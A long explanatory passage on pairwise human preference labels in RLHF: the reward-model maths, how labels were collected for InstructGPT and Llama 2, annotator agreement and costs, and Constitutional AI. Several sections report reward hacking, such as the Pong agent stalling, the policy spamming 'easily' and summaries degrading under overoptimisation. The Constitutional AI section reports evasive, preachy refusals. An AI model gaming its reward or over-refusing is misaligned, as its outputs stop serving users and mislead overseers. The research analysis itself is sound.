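# The limits of pairwise human preference labels for training reward models

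## How a choice between two answers becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator, whom the developer pays or recruits, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Researchers call this a pairwise comparison. The annotator is usually not the person who wrote the prompt. From thousands of these comparisons, developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have all had some training of this kind.

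### Why the reward has to be learned

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. For some tasks the reward is easy to compute: a game has a score, a program passes or fails its tests, and a sum has a right answer. Nobody has written a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. ROUGE, a common automatic score for summaries, measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with annotators' choices while training models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. When both summaries came from models that had only imitated human examples, ROUGE scored the annotator's choice higher about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human choices, whose summaries were better, this fell to about 50%, no better than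 chance.

Developers also train models to copy good answers written by people, usually as a first stage. But Stiennon and colleagues point out that the copying objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it rewards the model for reproducing weak human examples along with strong ones. Copying also requires someone who can write the answer. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues for preference data on the grounds that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one.

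Comparing two answers seems to suit people better than giving each a mark out of ten, and to lose little. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found early on that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, while tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful.

### Where the method came from

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), work at OpenAI and DeepMind on games and simulated robots. It was motivated by tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where a programmer cannot define success in terms of the robot's sensors. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Their program fitted a reward to the answers,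 trained the agent on that reward, and sent the judges new clips as the agent changed. Others had already learned rewards from comparisons, but this work did it with deep neural networks on hard tasks while keeping the amount of human time manageable. An agent of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could grade by hand, so the learned reward replaced human judgement for nearly all of it. With 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips.

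The same experiments gave some support for using comparisons instead of scores. Using a simulated judge, Christiano and colleagues fitted one reward model to comparisons and another to the true scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered, and the agent exploited what the model missed. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

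Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and the work on Reddit summaries followed in 2020. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to train a model on general requests from OpenAI's customers. That model was InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

### From the prompt to the score

Developers start with a language model they have already tuned on example answers. They give it a prompt and draw two answers, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. An annotator reads both and chooses one. The developers then store the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer as one row in a database.

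To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and replace its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that produces a single number. Call this number r(a) for answer a. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

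The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Training then looks for scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means making this loss small on average over all the rows:

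loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the annotator will pick the first answer. If the annotator does, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picks the second, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training then moves the two scores in proportion to the slope of the loss, whose size equals the probability the model gave to the answer that was not picked. Picking the first answer widens the gap between the scores with a slope of 0.31, and picking the second narrows it with a slope of 0.69. If each score moves by a tenth of the slope, picking the second answer lowers the first score to 1.13 and raises the second to 0.47, and the predicted chance that the first answer wins drops from 69% to 66%.

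The scores settle when the pushes in each direction cancel. If annotators judged this pair a hundred times and chose the first answer 69 times, 69 pushes of 0.31 would widen the gap and 31 pushes of 0.69 would narrow it by the same amount, so it would stay at 0.8. The gap therefore reflects how often annotators choose one answer over the other. It is the same whether one person picks the first answer 69% of the time or 69% of a group always picks it, which matters a good deal when many people share one reward model.

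The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.4, and Ouyang and colleagues shift the scale so that the answers written by their annotators average zero. A high score therefore does not show that an answer is good, since a comparison of two bad answers also produces a winner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model needs testing on comparisons that were not used to train it, and on the behaviour it produces, because its raw score has no absolute meaning.

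The plain formula also assumes that annotators almost never make mistakes when the gap is large. At a gap of 8, it gives the favourite a 99.97% chance of being chosen, so a single mistaken click produces a loss of 8. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. This keeps the probability of either choice from falling below 5% and limits the loss from a single error to about 3. The summarisation and InstructGPT teams published losses without this allowance.

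### From the score to the trained model

In the last step developers train the policy, which is the language model itself, now under reinforcement learning. It receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets the reward model's score, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers. The reward on which the policy trains has a second term:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

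Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start has a penalty of 0.46, so the increase is worthwhile only if the reward model scores that answer well above the alternatives.

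The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a narrow range of answers and is unreliable outside it. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from novels in a cheerful tone, using an automatic classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. Without the penalty, the policy wrote strings of disconnected words, repeating "easily" and "instantly" over and over, and the classifier rated this text 99.97% positive.

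The penalty reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model with progressively weaker penalties, then asked annotators to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. The policy can therefore exploit and amplify any systematic error in the labels or in what the reward model learns from them.

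### What one comparison leaves out

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference record usually contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The book describes the labels as judgements that people make under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, but most of this context never reaches the reward model.

The label does not record why an annotator chose an answer. The annotator may have preferred it because it was accurate, because it was polite, or because it sounded confident despite being wrong. The reward model has to infer from many comparisons which features mattered, and it can infer the wrong ones. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits also made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested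 preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The model had apparently learned to favor length more than people did. Annotators could instead explain their choices or correct the answers, as both OpenAI teams proposed. Ouyang and colleagues concede that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal". But richer feedback is harder to collect, and according to Lambert, developers make little use of it.

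The label also omits the strength of the preference. Many interfaces ask whether an answer is slightly or much better, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces this rating to chosen and rejected before training. The 2017 experiments kept somewhat more information, because a judge could call two clips equal, which pulled their scores together, or impossible to compare, which removed the pair. It is unclear how much losing the strength of preferences matters. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested a way to restore it, using a dataset in which annotators had marked each preference as slight or clear. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose by 0.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The paper suggests that people's own reports of strength are noisy and that the dataset had an uneven mix of the two labels. This null result on one dataset counts against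 treating the missing strength as the main defect, though it does not show that strength is worthless.

The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the answer, not on who chose between the answers. Some datasets record details about their annotators, such as their expertise, but the standard loss doesn't use them, so it cannot distinguish a disagreement between two careful people from a mistake by one of them.

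The label also does not show whose preferences the annotator was trying to represent. Ouyang and colleagues asked their annotators to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted, and acknowledged that this guess could differ from what the user meant. Such a choice is a prediction of a stranger's preference, shaped by the developer's instructions. Another annotator, or the same one at another time, may simply pick the answer they personally prefer. Lambert lists whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values as an open question.

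### Three claims against human labels

Critics of the method make three claims that need separate tests. One is that human comparisons cost too much. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, March 2026) gives "costly human annotations" as a reason to use citation counts as labels instead. Cost was hardly an obstacle at first. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing. But their judges needed only three to five seconds to compare two short clips, and comparing two long answers to a hard question takes much longer.

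Another claim is that after the first batches, further comparisons improve the reward model only slowly. There is some reason to expect this, since a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, however long the annotator spent reading. Only experiments can show how slowly the reward model improves and whether the labels or the model limit its improvement.

Tong and colleagues' last claim is that RLHF cannot reflect "community-level preferences through individual preferences alone". They cite no source for this, although they cite the summarisation and InstructGPT papers on the cost of annotation. The claim is more serious than the one about cost, because more money would not fix the problem. If adding up separate choices misrepresents what a group wants, then collecting more labels, whether from annotators or from a cheap machine that imitates them, gives a more precise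 estimate of the wrong quantity.

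## How the summarisation and InstructGPT teams collected their comparisons

The cost of a human comparison depends on the work needed to produce it. Three papers from overlapping teams at OpenAI, published in 2019, 2020 and 2022, describe that work in enough detail to reconstruct it. Each team trained its main reward models on data from tens of thousands of labelling tasks. The way the teams recruited, trained and checked their labellers changed more than the number of tasks.

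### Labelling while the policy trained

Ziegler and colleagues got their labels in 2019 through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In two of their tasks, a model continued a passage from a novel, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. About 5,000 labels were enough for each continuation task, while the largest summarisation runs used 60,000.

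These annotators did not make pairwise comparisons in the strict sense. They saw four answers and picked the best, because someone who has already read a long post can judge two more summaries of it with less effort than starting on a new post. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to this case:

P(a is picked) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b) + e^r(c) + e^r(d))

When four answers have equal scores, each has a 25% chance of being chosen. A choice among four answers carries up to two bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two.

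In the main summarisation runs, labelling and training happened at the same time. The program trained a reward model on an initial set of labels and began training the policy against it. It then sent annotators new answers from the changing policy, and retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels so far. It kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for annotators, and paused the policy whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Three-quarters of the labels still to come at the start of training were due by the halfway point.

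Collecting labels during training seemed to improve summaries. Annotators preferred the resulting summaries about two times in three over those of a policy trained on 60,000 labels collected in advance. On the style tasks, it made no visible difference.

But the speed made it hard to check the annotators' work. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators, using short written instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had labelled. It then took questions on which these annotators agreed, mixed them as tests into the work of a larger pool of freelancers, and dropped those who did badly. The test questions used answers from the original model, so they began to look different from the real ones as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. The reported label counts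 also leave out the test questions and the discarded work, so they somewhat understate the human effort.

To measure agreement, Scale gave 5% of the questions to five annotators each. Two annotators picked the same answer 38% of the time on the cheerful continuations and 46% on the Reddit summaries, where random picking would give 25%. Two researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time on the continuations and 61% on the summaries, while a researcher and an annotator agreed 44% and 38% of the time. These figures come from a table in the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators. The table is probably more reliable, since it lists each kind of pair separately. If it is correct, annotators judging Reddit summaries agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, although the margins of error are wide enough that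 this could be chance.

The trained policies gave better evidence that the annotators had a different standard. The policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. Annotators slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the source.

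Ziegler and colleagues had told annotators to mark down inaccurate summaries but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human examples. The annotators' choices were therefore partly reasonable, but the researchers also suspected that some annotators were mainly checking for copying because it was quick. They concluded that data quality was probably what limited their results, and planned to collect future labels in batches.

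An accident in the same project shows how little contact the annotators had with the researchers training the model. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured text that annotators would rate low. The annotators followed instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They later wrote that allowing any annotator to stop a run could have prevented it.

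### Batches, training and a chat room

Stiennon and colleagues separated labelling from training in their 2020 work on Reddit summaries. They sent annotators a large batch of comparisons, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and then sent another batch. Annotators now chose between two summaries instead of four.

The researchers began by making many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few annotators, talked through disagreements, and used what they learned to write instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators did a paid training round on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement. It paid annotators by the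 hour rather than per comparison, so they had no direct reward for rushing.

Annotators for the summarisation team worked on a website that the team had built. Before seeing the Reddit post, an annotator read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The annotator then compared the summaries and marked the choice on a nine-point scale of confidence. Annotators could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and sometimes on individual video calls.

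Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions were also given to others, which let the summarisation team compare annotators, show them where they disagreed and dismiss the weakest. Annotators' standards can also drift as they get used to a task, so most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same baseline model. The team checked that how often each won stayed roughly constant.

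Annotators and researchers agreed much more than in 2019. Across the comparisons used to train the reward models, annotators chose the same summary as a researcher about 73% of the time. On the subset that researchers had labelled most, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choice gives 50% agreement here, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 73% becomes 0.46, and the 38% agreement between researchers and annotators on Reddit summaries in 2019 becomes 0.17. The comparison is crude because the models and the format had also changed, but the gap is large.

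Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and report that the training set needed "thousands of labeler hours" and significant time from the researchers. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison, whereas comparing video clips of robots in 2017 took three to five seconds. The team did not run an important control, which was to pay annotators to write summaries for a similar number of hours and train a model on the results, because it would have been "prohibitively expensive". Their experiment therefore does not show that comparing summaries is a better use of annotators' time than writing them.

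The shared pool was for checking annotators. Most comparisons outside it got a single label, "in order to maximize label throughput", even though the team had found that a majority vote of three annotators matched the researchers more often. A single label cannot show whether the choice was close. The annotator's confidence rating gives some idea, but discarding less confident labels made the reward model worse, and excluding annotators with lower agreement rates did not help. Anthropic nevertheless filtered its comparisons. Its 2022 paper on training an assistant, as quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, kept a comparison only if the annotator had expressed more than the weakest available preference.

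### Ranking four to nine answers at once

Ouyang and colleagues had a harder task to staff because their annotators judged stories, emails, code, advice and whatever else OpenAI's customers had asked for. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, of which 26,584 came from customers and 6,623 from the annotators. The annotators had to write the first prompts because customers seldom typed plain instructions into the earlier GPT-3 models.

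Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged offensive or sensitive text, ranked answers that the researchers had also ranked, and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The researchers kept the group small so that they could stay in close contact with people doing the job full-time. The training prompts come to about 830 per contractor if divided equally. The contractors also wrote example answers and evaluated the finished models.

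For each prompt, an annotator saw several answers. The annotator gave each one a mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice, then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. The instructions changed during the project, including which qualities came first. Annotators prioritised helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. The reward model therefore learned from judgements made under different priorities from those used to test the results.

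Ranking gave the InstructGPT team more comparisons from each reading of a prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, and K ranged from 4 to 9, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. For 33,207 prompts, that is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the number of pairs was an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts.

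The pairs from one ranking give less information than the same number of separate comparisons. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds nothing. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry. The pairs also share one prompt, one annotator and one sitting.

When training the reward model, the team at first shuffled all the pairs together, as it would with unrelated comparisons. But each answer appears in K−1 pairs, so with nine answers, a single pass through the data could update the model on the same answer eight separate times. The model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the answers it had seen at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

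The fix was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model scores each answer once, the program averages the loss over every pair in the ranking, and the model gets one adjustment from the whole set:

loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × the sum of log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) over all pairs

Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons rose considerably. The method also reduced computation, because the reward model scored each answer only once, however many pairs it appeared in. Because the formula divides by the number of pairs, a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. For training purposes, the dataset was therefore closer to 33,000 rankings than to a million comparisons, and comparing its pair count with the size of a dataset of separate choices would be misleading.

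As in the summarisation project, the InstructGPT team had most items labelled only once, this time explicitly "for cost reasons". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated labels would have helped to identify prompts on which people disagree. The practice has continued. *ResponseRank*, a 2025 paper on strength of preference, used a dataset called MultiPref, which has four judgements of every pair from a pool of 227 annotators. It used only one judgement per pair, chosen at random, to imitate "typical RLHF data collection".

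### Why developers collect again after each round

As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers become less like those the reward model scores reliably. Developers therefore sample answers from the new policy, have annotators compare them, and retrain the reward model.

The summarisation project collected labels over several rounds, adding each new batch to the existing dataset. It trained successive reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 labels. Stiennon and colleagues admit that they had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare, and chose what seemed best at the time.

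Later rounds can also be harder to label. Of the roughly 17,600 labels added in the last round, nearly half compared two summaries from the same policy, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues cite this as an example of the most difficult kind of comparison. Researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, against 80% when one summary came from the baseline model and the other from a person. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons may therefore pay for labels that are less reliable than the first ones.

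Some projects don't need many rounds of label collection. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved answers from models that had only imitated human examples, and a minority involved answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Fresh labels did not improve results on Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks. How often a team has to collect new labels presumably depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point.

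### Llama 2 and the move to more than a million

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of openly released chat models, describes the same cycle on a much larger scale. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF as the labels came in. It gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning because, according to the paper, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it has not been trained on the latest chat model's answers.

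Meta's total is about 22 times the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. Each of Meta's comparisons was a choice between two answers, so rankings did not inflate the count as they did for InstructGPT. A conversation with one of its answers averaged about 800 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 250 in Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset.

Annotators wrote a prompt themselves and then chose between answers from two different versions of the model. Some worked under instructions about helpfulness and others under instructions about safety, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each. They also marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Most developers discard this kind of rating, but Meta put it into the loss:

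loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin m is larger for a clear preference than for a slight one, which pushes the two scores further apart. *Llama 2* reports that this made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs where one answer was clearly better.

Meta also shifted human effort from writing answers to comparing them. It stopped collecting example answers at 27,540. When the researchers checked 180 examples, they were surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good as those written by annotators. At that point the model had less to learn from more human-written examples, but annotators could still say which of two good answers they preferred.

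### What is known about collection in 2025 and 2026

No recent account of a leading company's labelling is as detailed as the early OpenAI papers. The best general description is *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF. A developer usually buys comparisons from a specialist company after they agree on long written instructions. Work that needs scarce expertise, such as mathematics or programming, has to be booked weeks ahead.

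A smaller contract might run for six weeks, with a delivery every week. The developer uses the first deliveries mostly to work out what to ask for, and expects to discard more of that data than of later deliveries. If things go well, the labels are visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. The developer needs its training and testing systems ready before the first delivery, because annotators should be judging answers from the model now in training, or a closely related one, and labels become outdated if they aren't used promptly. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

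Researchers outside these companies mostly reuse public data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets made for training models are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. *RightDiff* (2026), a reward-modelling paper from November, draws on a pool of about 109,000 pairs from four public collections. One of them is HelpSteer3, for which professional annotators wrote reasons for their preferences. Another needs no annotators to choose between answers, because its makers planted bugs in working programs and paired each broken version with the correct one.

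Older data also remains in use. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) runs one of its experiments on 160,800 pairs from the dataset that Anthropic described in 2022. The paper studies how to choose what to send to annotators, which Stiennon and colleagues had left to judgement. A smaller experiment had 1,000 candidate prompts and a limit of 175 comparisons. Choosing the comparisons by a statistical design, rather than taking the first 175, gave a policy with more reward for the same distance from the starting model.

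Academic teams that collect their own labels tend to work on a far smaller scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, collected 972 judgements. The researchers discarded 151 because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour, leaving 821 from 87 people.

Another approach is to ask the public. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people by January 2024, nine months after it opened. The French government runs a similar service, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026). The votes are openly licensed, and about 89% of the data is in French, which is useful because most public preference data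 is in English. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes training on the choices users make when a chat product shows them two answers side by side.

Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they don't have to guess what a stranger wanted. But its figures work out at fewer than three votes per visitor. The training rounds, shared questions and office hours that OpenAI used to raise agreement are hardly possible with people who vote so few times.

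Lambert reports that professional workforces still produce the preference data for the most popular models. He also notes that many teams new to RLHF skip collecting human preferences and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. The leading developers use AI feedback too, but the balance between human and machine labels used to train their latest models is not public.

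## What human comparisons cost and what labels written by models save

Comparing two long answers about tax law is slow, and the annotator may need to be a tax lawyer. Annotators' time and pay account for much of the cost, but checking the labels, managing the project and collecting new labels after the model changes can add just as much.

### A formula and two budgets

A rough formula for the cost of a collection project is:

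cost = R × [N × k × (1 + q) × (t / 60) × w / s + H]

N is the number of pairs in one round of collection, k is the number of labels per pair, t is the number of minutes an annotator needs to read and judge one pair, and w is the annotator's hourly pay. Quality control increases the number of labels by a fraction q. The share of the developer's payment that reaches annotators is s, and labelling companies keep the rest. H is the cost of the developer's own researchers for one round, and R is the number of rounds.

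The two budgets below are illustrative, and each line includes the costs above it. They assume one label per pair, plus 15% for quality control, the middle of the range that Stiennon and colleagues used for shared questions. They also assume that annotators receive two-thirds of the price and that each round takes $100,000 of researchers' time.

| | General comparisons | Expert comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
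| Pairs | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Time and pay | 5 minutes at $20 an hour | 20 minutes at $150 an hour |
| Hours of work | 8,333 | 3,333 |
| Annotators' pay | $166,667 | $500,000 |
| With quality control | $191,667 | $575,000 |
| With the labelling company's share | $287,500 | $862,500 |
| With researchers' time | $387,500 | $962,500 |
| With a second round of the same size | $775,000 | $1,925,000 |

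In pay alone, a general comparison costs $1.67 and an expert comparison costs $50. The expert comparison costs 30 times as much because it takes four times as long and the expert earns 7.5 times as much per hour. By the last line, both projects cost about four times the original wages or more. Three labels per pair would raise first-round pay for the two projects to $500,000 and $1.5 million before other costs, which helps explain why the OpenAI teams usually settled for one.

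These totals are in line with what developers pay. Lambert puts a small six-week contract for preference data at about $500,000. At the table's prices, including quality control and the company's share, that would buy about 174,000 general comparisons or 5,800 expert ones. If the developer then discards a quarter of the labels, each usable one costs a third more. The prices also leave out the trouble of enforcing a contract. Lambert reports that some data companies delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

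### What developers paid in 2025 and 2026

Bloomberg found recruiters offering attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advertised rates were $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Average pay is probably lower, since some of these figures are the top of a range. At $400 an hour, a 20-minute comparison would cost $133 before overhead.

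The finances of Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers, give an idea of the total spending. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, by its own figure, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. The Information, a technology news site, obtained a financial document that put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose AI models. Its report is summarised in Chinese in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). According to the same summary, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year by June, and about two-thirds of it went to contractors. That is roughly $3.7 million a day, close to Mercor's own figure.

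Other labelling companies are of similar size. Bloomberg reported that Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang cite these figures to argue that human data now costs developers more than the computing for a training run.

Zhu and Kang's most striking example is SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. The computing to train it cost $360. They estimate that its 600 expert annotations cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much. That is $100 per annotation, which would pay for 40 minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour. They add that even if they have overestimated the price tenfold, the data still cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

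The price seems reasonable, but the example is weak evidence about preference labels. SkyRL-SQL was trained on problems whose answers a program can check, so nobody had to choose between two responses. The ratio is also high partly because the training run was so small. For MiniMax-M1, a much larger model, Zhu and Kang get a ratio of 28 by assuming that people labelled all 140,000 training examples at $100 each. The labels would cost $14 million, compared with $500,000 for computing.

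They also compare whole markets, and find that the labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of that year's leading models. This ratio probably overstates how much a leading developer spends on data relative to computing, because the revenue includes work for customers who were training other models, while the computing figure covers only final training runs, not experiments or the construction of data centres.

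### How much of this money buys comparisons

None of these revenue figures separates pairwise comparisons from other work, which now seems to make up much of what experts do. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), the chief executive of Mercor, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He describes its business as testing models, training them further after their initial training, and building training environments. He does not mention comparisons, though some of the training work may involve them. Mercor also bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for training AI agents.

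Developers first built judging models to produce cheap preference labels, and they also use the same kind of model to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert writes for a task. Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers.

Rubrics and environments spread the cost of an expert's time over many more answers than comparisons do, since each comparison covers only one pair. If an expert spends two hours on a rubric at $150 an hour, and a model uses it to grade 10,000 answers, the expert's work costs three cents per answer. The rubric also stays useful when the model changes, unlike a set of comparisons, because it describes the task instead of particular answers.

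Some of the money still pays for preference data. The Chinese summary of The Information's report describes Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, as focused on RLHF and expert preference data. The growth of these companies mainly shows that expert judgement is expensive and in demand. It does not show how much developers spend on comparisons.

### Labels from written principles

The main way to reduce the cost of human comparisons is to have a language model make the comparisons instead. A few projects look for free signals, such as forum votes and citations. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used AI feedback, with no human labels of harmfulness, to train an assistant to avoid harm.

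They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They then had it criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite the answer. After repeating this several times, they trained a model on the rewritten answers. That model produced the pairs for the next stage.

To label a pair, the researchers gave another model the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one of 16 principles picked at random. One principle asked which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The label was the probability that the model assigned to each letter. If p is the probability for answer a, the loss for training the reward model becomes:

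loss = −p log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

If a model's label gives the probability p that response a is better than response b, the training loss is smallest when σ(r(a) − r(b)) equals p. A single label of 0.69 therefore pulls the gap between the scores towards 0.8, whereas a single click from a human annotator, recorded as 0 or 1, pushes the scores apart without limit. Anthropic got much better results with these probabilities than with labels of 0 or 1.

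The team also tried having the labelling model write out its reasoning before choosing. Its probabilities were then nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% mostly fixed this. At 60%, the gap between the two answers' scores settles at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so no pair could push the scores far apart.

People still supplied a large part of the data. Bai and colleagues replaced human harmlessness labels with 182,831 comparisons made by the model and mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

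Human evaluators found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm, and not much less helpful. But the evaluators' instructions favoured the new assistant. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked only which answer was more harmless, which rewarded evasive replies. For the new tests, it told evaluators to prefer answers that explained their objections over answers that dodged the question, so the older model lost points for behaviour that its training labels had rewarded.

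AI feedback also saves money when the labelling criteria change, which the price per label doesn't reflect. After changing its mind about evasive answers, Anthropic could rewrite a few sentences of the principles and rerun the labelling program instead of paying people to judge the pairs again. The researchers did this when too much training made the assistant preachy and prone to stock reassurances, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". They reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

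### Labels from a prompt

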